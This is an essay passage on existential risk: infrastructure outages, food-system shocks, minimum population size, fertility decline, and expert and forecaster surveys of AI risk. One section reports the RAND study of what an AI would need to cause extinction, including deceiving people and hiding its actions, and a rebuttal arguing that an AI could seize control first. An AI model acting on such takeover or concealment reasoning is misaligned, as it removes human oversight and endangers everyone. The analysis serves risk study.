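In November the FAO still forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes, the second-highest on record, with stocks equal to 32.4% of a year's use, or about four months' worth (WAM, *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027*, 2026). Some of those stocks are grain that Russia and Ukraine have been unable to export. The shock may also affect later harvests, because the FAO (2026) reported in December that fertiliser and fuel costs were affecting farmers' decisions about planting wheat. So far the food system has coped with a partial loss of fertiliser, but it has never faced a sudden and total loss.

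### Three recent failures

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update. NBC 5 Chicago's *Widespread technology outage grounds flights, disrupts other services in Chicago area* quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive as saying the defect was in a single update for Windows, so Mac and Linux computers were not affected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. By that night airlines had cancelled more than 3,000 flights to, from or within the United States, according to WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages*. A Boston hospital called off non-urgent surgery, and its nurses went back to paper charts. CrowdStrike soon corrected the update, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, and staff had to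 repair them one at a time.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with excessive voltage, not a power shortage. Generators hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Coils called shunt reactors do the same. Around noon, operators in Spain calmed unusual swings in the grid by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines. This left the lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage.

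The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse second by second. At 12:32:57, equipment near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to balance the lost generation, which is the usual defence, but cutting demand does not correct excess voltage and can make it worse.

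Spain and Portugal reported eight deaths from the 2025 blackout. Four came from fires or carbon monoxide, which are risks when people light candles or run generators indoors. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looked for less obvious deaths by using records from 2010 onwards to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days (plausible range 28 to 300). Most were women over 84.

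Portugal had no clear excess. Over the full week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72 excess deaths, with a range from 202 fewer than expected to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, or the calmer days may have hidden a real effect. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but its range included zero. The blackout therefore probably killed more people than the official count, though the number is very uncertain.

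In November 2026, several large American systems failed within six days. Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, went down on 12 November for about a day or longer. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that a Microsoft executive blamed an undetected software defect combined with extra traffic and reduced server capacity. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that the FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites. JPMorgan Chase then attributed its outage to a software bug, and Apple attributed its own to a faulty internal update. The National Security Agency said its network had degraded during routine maintenance.

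Officials denied that the failures were connected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a link, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed online rumours of a coming 90-day blackout. Financial Express' *America's week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours* adds that people had been sharing a 2023 episode of *The Simpsons* as a supposed prediction. The Associated Press reported one indirect connection to AI. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to work to patch security flaws, and organisations have been hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

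The air-traffic failure was the most serious of the November outages for public safety, and it makes the closest comparison with the other two.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Iberian blackout, April 2025 | US air traffic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Defective software update | Rising voltage and successive disconnections | Flood of data from two sites |
| Reach | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | Mainland Spain and Portugal | 17 of 22 major control centres |
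| Deaths | No official count | 8 reported; perhaps 28 to 300 extra in Spain over three days | No official count |
| Recovery | Hours to about a week | About 10 to 18 hours | Nearly five hours, then days of disrupted flights |
| Fallback | Paper records and repairs by hand | Generators, batteries and neighbouring grids | Working radios and radar, and keeping aircraft on the ground |

### How a local fault spreads

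Engineers can describe a cascade with a simple model. Suppose each failed component causes R others to fail on average. If R is below 1, a single fault leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures. That is two failures if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until it reaches a barrier or runs out of connected components. A system can therefore become slightly more tightly coupled every year, with little visible effect, and then suffer a failure much larger than any before. Real cascades are less regular. In Spain each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining generators, so R was effectively increasing as the cascade ran.

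In the CrowdStrike failure, computers crashed together because they ran software from the same supplier. It was not a cascade in this sense, because the computers did not crash one another. Engineers had feared that the Year 2000 bug would strike many systems at once in much the same way. Adding backup computers would not have helped if they ran the same software.

Ordinary safety checks can miss such shared weaknesses. The news agency Lusa (2025) reported that coordination centres had rated the Iberian grid "N-1 safe" the day before the blackout, meaning it could survive the loss of any one component. That standard offers little protection when many generators react to the same rising voltage. Even a safety exercise can cause a failure. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* explains that the payroll company Workday was testing its disaster-recovery site on 13 November 2026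 when the site connected to live databases, and Workday had to shut customers out to protect their data.

Recovery is slower when the repair depends on the thing that has failed. Most power stations need electricity to start their pumps and controls. Grid operators rely on a few *black-start* plants, which can start unaided, to build small islands of working grid, and then join the islands together. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight such islands by 15:30, although some first attempts failed. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that communication problems between grid companies and large users also hampered the work. This was a mild version of the problem with Forster's Mending Apparatus, because some equipment could start without the grid and the neighbouring countries still had power.

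That outside help arrived quickly. Spain's grid operator had power at a substation near the French border by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Engineers restored power using hydroelectric plants and supplies from France and Morocco (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*). France could help because automatic equipment had cut its grid off from Spain's in time. By 07:00 the next morning, the Spanish operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

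Spare equipment gave patients and hospitals more time. Portable oxygen machines run for two to eight hours on a battery, and many patients at home also had an oxygen cylinder. Hospitals had generators. But *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Mobile phone masts stopped as their batteries ran down, so managers struggled to call in off-duty staff. At least one patient died when a home ventilator lost power.

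Manual procedures helped only where people remembered them and had time to use them. Some Spanish ambulance services still owned old-fashioned radios that did not need a mobile network, but staff were often unfamiliar with them. On the grid, manual operation was part of the problem. Operators had to switch on the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and nobody could have connected the rest within seconds. More automation would make this kind of blackout less likely, but it would also give operators less practice at controlling voltage themselves.

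### Failures longer than any on record

Short outages cannot establish what a permanent one would do. Multiplying the estimate of 167 extra deaths from Spain's ten-hour outage to cover a year would give a worthless figure of about 146,000 deaths, or 0.3% of the population. Batteries, fuel and medicines last through the first day but not the first month, so deaths could rise far faster than this calculation assumes. On the other hand, people would move, improvise and repair things, and a ten-hour outage shows almost nothing about either effect.

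After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, some customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, roughly 0.1% of the population, though they could not separate the effects of the power cuts from those of the other damage. The mainland sent supplies and repair crews throughout, but in a worldwide failure no unaffected region could send help.

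Researchers have only models for that case. They usually imagine an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or nuclear explosions at high altitude whose electromagnetic pulses destroy electrical equipment. In 2024 a team led by Jessica Moersdorf estimated what would happen to harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if such an event disabled industry everywhere. They worked out how today's yields vary with climate and with farmers' use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then recalculated the yields without the industrial inputs.

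Moersdorf's team assumed that farmers would ration their remaining stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel in the first year. Yields would fall by 15% to 37% that year, depending on the crop, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks had gone. The heaviest losses, up to 75%, would be in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, on some of the richest and most productive farmland. Most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs today.

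These estimates could be too optimistic. A farmer who uses no fertiliser or tractor today can still buy seed and metal tools from a working economy, so current yields on such farms may be higher than anyone could achieve after a global collapse of industry. Crop production also depends on electricity, both directly and through fuel. *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021) cites a figure of about 20% for electricity's share of the energy used in American crop production in 2012. Much of the rest came from fuels, but refineries and fuel pumps need electricity too.

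Still, a 48% loss from the 2026 cereal harvest would leave about 1,560 million tonnes, or just over half a kilogram per person per day. That is roughly 1,750 kilocalories, close to what many adults need to survive, before counting any other crop. But people would have to eat nearly all the grain themselves instead of feeding it to animals or turning it into fuel, and they would have to get it from farms to cities without the usual lorries, ports and payment systems.

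David Denkenberger, a co-author of the 2024 study, and his colleagues have spent years looking for substitutes. They propose planting more legumes to supply nitrogen, spreading wood ash as fertiliser, farming more land and giving people the crops that livestock now eat. Each idea relies on a known process, but nobody has tried them together on a continental scale, let alone with most communications down. Legumes take at least a season to help. Draught animals could replace some tractors, but breeding enough would take many years.

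Plans for other food disasters may not work after a loss of industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how people could eat if no crops would grow anywhere, but it assumes that infrastructure is otherwise undamaged. A loss of industry would leave the fields intact but not the factories.

When food arrives may matter as much as the size of the eventual harvest. Cereal stocks equal about four months of use, but much of that grain sits in a few exporting countries, and city shops hold far less. A city that received no deliveries could run out of food well before the next harvest, even if that harvest would have been large enough. We cannot tell from Moersdorf's yield figures how many people would survive until then, because that would depend on transport, rationing and public order.

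## Whether collapse or loss of control could end in extinction

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of the 8.2 billion people alive today would leave about 820,000 survivors, roughly the population of San Francisco. One that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,200, so it would have to kill 99 of every 100 people who could survive the first. Many of those people would live on remote islands, in mountains or in the far north. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore expect anyone who predicts extinction to explain why people everywhere would fail to stop the disaster, adapt to it or shelter from it.

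### How few people are enough

Humanity could also die out if too few people remained to sustain it. Biologists call the smallest group likely to last the *minimum viable population*, and its size depends on which dangers they consider. If the only danger is inbreeding, the number is small. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* describes conservation's 50/500 rule, under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt. Effective size is roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes, so the whole population usually has to be several times larger.

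Researchers who modelled an imaginary voyage to another star found that a crew of 98 could be enough to sustain a population, according to Live Science. But the crew would have to start as 49 unrelated couples, and their descendants would have to follow rules about who could have children together. The researchers later suggested that 500 people would be safer. Survivors of a catastrophe would include children, old people and close relatives, so more of them would be needed than in a chosen crew.

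Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people. She points out that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a group of about 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly. Much earlier, humanity's ancestors may have had an effective population of only about 1,280 for more than 100,000 years, according to the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. These groups show that recovery from small numbers is possible, but not how often it happens, because groups that died out have no descendants to study.

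Higher estimates also allow for disease, bad harvests and bad luck. *Living on the edge*, a model of how the Neanderthals died out, counts a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, but the modellers assumed that threshold rather than deriving it. Even if humanity did need 5,000 survivors, that would be fewer than one in a million of the people alive today.

### From collapse to extinction

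Rodriguez considers what would happen if nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport and government stopped working for more than six months. She judges how likely this would be to cause extinction within about a generation, given three different levels of initial damage. She does not estimate the likelihood of the catastrophes that could cause such a breakdown.

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
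|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if infrastructure and the climate are undamaged.

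She first argues that the food stocks, tools and fuel left by the dead would give survivors time to learn how to feed themselves. If half the population died, she expects this time to last between a year and a decade. With only 800,000 survivors, there would be far more supplies per person, and the time would depend on how long the supplies kept.

Rodriguez also assumes that enough people could farm, fish or hunt without modern industry. She accepts that this is harder than it sounds. Inuit had lived in the Arctic for centuries, but more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died there in the 1840s because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Still, she estimates that between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. Even if most of them lost their land or supplies, she expects that more than 50 million could carry on after the mildest of her three catastrophes.

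Her most important assumption is that scattered groups would succeed or fail independently. If there are n groups and each has a probability q of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is qⁿ. Suppose 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. Then

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. If the same people form 80 groups of 10,000, the probability rises to 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, which is her upper limit, the answer falls to about one in 5,000.

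A shared danger would change these results completely. Suppose there is a probability c that something kills every group at once, such as a lasting change in the climate. The total probability of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If c is 5%, the total is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez warns that her calculations understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked, as they could be by cooling or mutual distrust. She thinks wide separation would keep most links weak. But she spent only about an hour studying the natural disasters that 800,000 survivors would face, so her judgement of the worst case is rough.

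Rodriguez's analysis makes it hard to believe that a sudden failure of machines could cause extinction today, while so many people still live by subsistence farming. Gradual dependence could change this over several generations. If automated farms replaced subsistence farming everywhere, far fewer people would know how to live without industry. If shops and cities also held smaller stocks, survivors would have less time to learn. Her estimates would then be too optimistic, though survivors would still have books and land, and only a few thousand would need to succeed.

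### Could an AI do it on purpose?

In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of how AI might cause extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove this. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried, but not whether it would try.

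They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. They considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary towards the poles. But gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable.

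The team therefore could not rule out extinction. But they found that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. An AI would need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
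4. It would have to keep operating without people, because it would still have survivors to kill after society collapsed.

Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, but the study's finding about accidents concerns what the AI would have to do after that. The finding is persuasive for the three threats in the study, because isolated communities tend to escape a disaster unless something pursues them. It does not cover other threats.

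Gradual dependence could supply much of this list without anyone planning it. If people handed factories and power grids to AI because it ran them better, AI would already control important physical systems. If the economy no longer needed human workers, it could continue after they died. If most people welcomed the process, nobody would need to hide it. The objective of causing extinction would still be missing, so an unplanned path to extinction has to include some side effect that kills people as thoroughly as a deliberate campaign would.

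Benjamin Boudreaux, another RAND researcher, worries that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" whose small harms add up and weaken both institutions and people's power to direct their own lives. He is describing disempowerment rather than extinction.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take control after killing few people or none, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that a highly capable AI need not limit itself to the three threats RAND had studied.

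This is a good reply to the argument that killing everyone quickly would be too difficult. Communities that isolated themselves from a disease might survive for years, but perhaps not for centuries against an AI that controlled the rest of the world. The AI would no longer need to hide its plans or persuade anyone to help.

The reply does not explain why an AI that already had control would want to kill people. The Dutch survived their defeat, and the occupiers used their labour. An AI might have no use for human labour, but indifference alone would not make it search for every remaining village. To cause extinction, it would need either a reason to kill people or another aim whose pursuit made the planet uninhabitable.

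A small annual risk also adds up over a long enough time. If the systems in control had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 63%. But this assumes that the annual risk never falls and that people never regain control. Both assumptions concern permanent disempowerment, which the Observatory takes as its starting point. A gradual process would also give people more time to notice the danger while they could still act.

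### When land, food and energy go elsewhere

People who had lost their influence might die because the economy put land, food or energy to other uses. The Bengal famine of 1943 is a partial precedent. About three million people died, although the economist Amartya Sen later calculated that the province's food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer afford to eat. Some historians think Sen underestimated the crop failure, but they do not dispute that poor people were priced out of the market.

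In Bengal, peasants who grew their own rice did better than labourers who had to buy it. The authorities arranged subsidised food for factory workers in Calcutta because they needed them for the war. This is consistent with the theory that institutions protect the people they depend on, and it suggests that people whom no institution needed could go unprotected. But the famine killed about one person in twenty, and it ended when food became affordable again.

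Diversion could cause extinction only if people who grow their own food also lost their land in every country, including those with little land worth taking.

Colonisation has come closest to this. In Tasmania, the colonists wanted Aboriginal people's land for sheep and had little need of their labour. The result shows what can happen to people who have no influence over those who want their land. But some Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, although the island is much smaller than the territory an automated economy would have to clear.

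Many other species have died out because people took their habitat, usually without intending to exterminate them. These species often lived only on one island or in one kind of forest. Rats have survived centuries of deliberate attempts to kill them because, like people, they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

An unintended process would be more dangerous if it harmed people wherever they lived, as waste heat could. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If an automated economy increased energy use by 3% a year with nuclear fusion or another source that adds to the heat from the Sun, after 250 years it would release about a quarter as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. That would warm the planet by roughly 15°C. After 300 years the warming would exceed 50°C, and even people with their own farms would not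 be protected.

The calculation shows that growth could in principle kill everyone without anyone intending harm, but it is not a forecast. World energy use has recently grown more slowly than 3% a year, and growth could level off or move into space long before the planet became uninhabitable. Machines also need cooling, so their owners would have their own reasons to limit the heat. But some machines could work at temperatures that would kill people, and people without influence could not make the owners keep temperatures lower.

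Feeding people would also take a shrinking share of a growing economy. The food energy that 8.2 billion people need equals about 4% of the energy the world uses today. If energy use grew nineteenfold, that share would fall to about 0.2%. Charity or a guaranteed food supply would therefore take few of the economy's resources, but someone with power would have to want to provide it. A complete argument for extinction by diversion would need a reason why nobody fed even a few thousand people.

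### Too few births

Humanity could also disappear without anyone dying early, if people had too few children for long enough. The population replaces itself when women have an average of about 2.1 children each. The figure is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born and some children die before adulthood. If women average 1.4 births, each generation is

1.4 / 2.1 ≈ 2/3

as large as the last. To find how many generations it would take for 8.2 billion people to fall to 1,000, solve

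8.2 billion × (2/3)ⁿ = 1,000,

which gives

n = ln(8,200,000) / ln(1.5) ≈ 39.

At 30 years a generation, this is about 1,200 years. The result depends heavily on the birth rate, and would be about 3,100 years at 1.8 births per woman and 640 years at 1.0. The starting population matters much less. Reason reports that demographers expect a peak of just over ten billion later this century, but starting from ten billion would add only about 15 years at 1.4 births per woman.

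Such birth rates are already normal. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) give averages of 1.5 children per woman for Europe and 1.2 for East Asia, and say that two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to prevent eventual population decline. If the whole world settled at 1.66, the US rate at the time, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to below ten million by 2445.

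That would be a huge decline but far from extinction. Ten million births a year would support roughly a billion people if people lived as long as they now do in rich countries. Geruso and Spears themselves doubt that the projection would hold all the way down to a last couple with only one child. In Geruso's *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a summary of the published chapter, the danger is that a much smaller population could fall victim to something a larger one would survive.

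Geruso and Spears have good evidence that low fertility can last for decades. Records from 27 countries show that women's average lifetime number of children has fallen below 1.9 since the generation born in 1950, and it has not risen back above two in any of them. They also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. No government policy has brought fertility back to replacement, and nobody has identified a force that would make it stop at two.

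But 1,200 years is a long time to extend a trend that began in most countries within the past 60 years. *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper* objects that land and housing would become much cheaper as the population fell, which might encourage larger families. It also points out that effective birth control is recent. When contraception was poor, people could have many children without particularly wanting them. Now those who want children tend to have more, and if that desire runs in families, it should become more common. Geruso and Spears reply that such a recovery is possible but that relying on it would be unwise.

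A very small population would face further difficulties. If medicine declined, more children would die and women would need more births to replace themselves. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 3.3 births per woman where only 60% survive. Chance could also end a lineage descended from a single woman, since one generation might have only sons or no children at all. Allowing for this, Cuaresma and colleagues conclude that a lineage needs an average of 2.7 births per woman to have any chance of lasting indefinitely.

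That conclusion is too strong, because six of the 100 simulated lineages kept growing at 2.1 births. Most of the others died out quickly, so chance is a serious danger to a tiny isolated group. It hardly matters in a population of millions, where one family's good luck offsets another's bad luck.

There is also no clear sign that dependence on machines is causing the decline in birth rates. Rates have fallen in countries with very different economies and policies, including some with little automation, and Geruso and Spears say nobody yet knows why. People might have fewer children if they came to prefer machine companions, an outcome close to the one in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, but present birth rates are not evidence that this is happening.

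### Would one group keep having children?

The 1,200-year calculation assumes that everyone has the same low fertility. Fertility could differ between groups and still lead to extinction, but a single group that replaced itself would be enough to prevent it.

A community of one million people who average 2.5 births per woman would grow by about 19% each generation if all their children stayed and had families of the same size. After 39 generations, when everyone else would number about 1,000, the community would have some 900 million people.

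Children often leave such communities, however. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show that a high-fertility group can still shrink. Let F be its fertility divided by the replacement rate, and p the share of its children who keep its habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group declines when

p × F < 1.

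For the community with 2.5 births, F is about 1.19, so at least 84% of the children must stay for the group to avoid shrinking. If only 80% stay, the group shrinks by about 5% a generation but still has about 150,000 members after 39 generations. Such a group could keep humanity going long after the rest of the population had almost disappeared.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which people can switch between the two groups in either direction. The high-fertility group has 1.2 daughters per woman, and 80% of its children stay in the group. The low-fertility group has 0.33 daughters per woman, and 25% of its children switch to the high-fertility group. Once each group's share of the population stabilizes, the total population shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. At that rate, it would take nearly 1,600 years to halve.

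The outcome also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In this simplified model, replacement is one daughter per woman, so today's 1.4 births per woman would be about 0.67 daughters. If the low-fertility group had 0.67 daughters instead of 0.33, with everything else unchanged, the population would grow by about 3.5% a generation. Arenberg and colleagues show that a high-fertility group does not guarantee population growth, but their example does not make extinction look likely.

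Their more worrying evidence is that fertility has been falling in high-fertility groups too. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, women who attended religious services had larger families than other women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the generations born in the 1940s and the 1970s. If every group eventually falls below replacement and stays there, the population will shrink even if children closely follow their parents.

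Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, expect the opposite. Studies of twins and families suggest that genes account for some of the variation in how many children people have. People from large families therefore tend to have slightly larger families, and they make up a growing share of each generation. Assuming that genes account for 30% of the variation, Collins and Page projected global fertility of 2.21 births per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100.

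Events so far support Arenberg and colleagues. Reason puts global fertility at 2.2 births per woman already, about the level Collins and Page expected in the 2090s. Any inherited tendency towards larger families has been too weak to offset changes in how people live. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by the economist Tom Vogl that differences in fertility between families raise the average by only about 4% in populations with fewer than three births per woman. But Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* also found, using data from 40 developing countries, that the link between parents' and children's fertility first weakens as birth rates fall and then strengthens. The effect may therefore grow.

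The slow effects of inheritance matter more over a thousand years than over a century. Geruso and Spears argue that a small group with consistently high fertility could not prevent a population decline over the next few hundred years, citing simulations by Warren in which such a group needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world population. But if everyone else had 1.4 births per woman, there would still be about 640,000 people outside the group after seven centuries, so the group would have time to prevent extinction.

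A decline on that scale would still leave humanity much more exposed to other dangers. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave 82 million survivors today, but only 6,400 if the population were 640,000. That is below the level at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not.

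## What surveys and forecasters say about the risk

Nobody has measured the final links in either chain to extinction, so researchers have asked AI experts and skilled forecasters to judge the overall risk. The best-known answer is 5%, the median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question also covered disempowerment, so this is not an estimate of the probability of extinction alone. Other groups' answers range from a fraction of 1% to 20% or more.

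### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Each respondent got one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The most general version asked for the probability of future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high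 answers.

The second version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The third asked only about outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%. These medians are inconsistent as a set of probabilities, since loss of control is just one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine, as a detailed plot does.

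Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods states that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also reports that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. This is good evidence that a few very worried researchers did not produce the result, though it cannot show how the 85% who never replied would have answered.

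Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because reading about the dangers persuades people, or because worried people read more about them.

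A more basic limitation is that the 5% figure combines extinction with disempowerment, so a newspaper that reports it as the chance of human extinction is misquoting the survey. AI Impacts did this deliberately, to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low, partly because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments.

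AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. Newer polls are much smaller. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

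In a poll of 103 AI researchers a month earlier, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). A "major risk" could fall short of extinction, and calling something plausible doesn't give it a probability.

### Superforecasters and specialists

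The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts make predictions too vague to check. He began asking people for the probabilities of precisely defined events with deadlines, and scored their answers afterwards. *Superforecasters* are people who have done exceptionally well at this, usually on questions settled within a year or two.

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

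The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1% (80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The median forecasts for extinction caused by AI were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so these figures include some futures with survivors.

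They also asked about a catastrophe in which AI killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. The specialists gave that 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives

3 / 12 = 25% and 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%.

These ratios are only rough guides to what anyone believed, because a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view. Still, the groups seem to have been much closer on how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction than on how likely the catastrophe was. Both ratios are high compared with Rodriguez's judgement that even a disaster that killed 90% of people would be very unlikely to lead to extinction. Forecasters may have been imagining an AI that kept killing people, which would threaten survivors much more than machines that had stopped working.

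Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust for what is new. Because no technology has ever wiped out humanity, they start with a low estimate. Specialists are more likely to start from what a system more capable than people could do, and such a system has no close historical comparison. The superforecasters' method has a proven record on questions about the next year or two, but nobody knows how well it works for an unprecedented event decades away.

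Selection probably also contributes to the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, whereas superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on other questions.

### What happened when they debated

The tournament's two groups argued for months without converging. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended with a median of 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that left population or economic output very low for a very long time, so a large, prosperous population that had permanently lost control would not have counted.

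The gap remained even though most participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides differed over what would happen in the long run, how quickly societies change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires.
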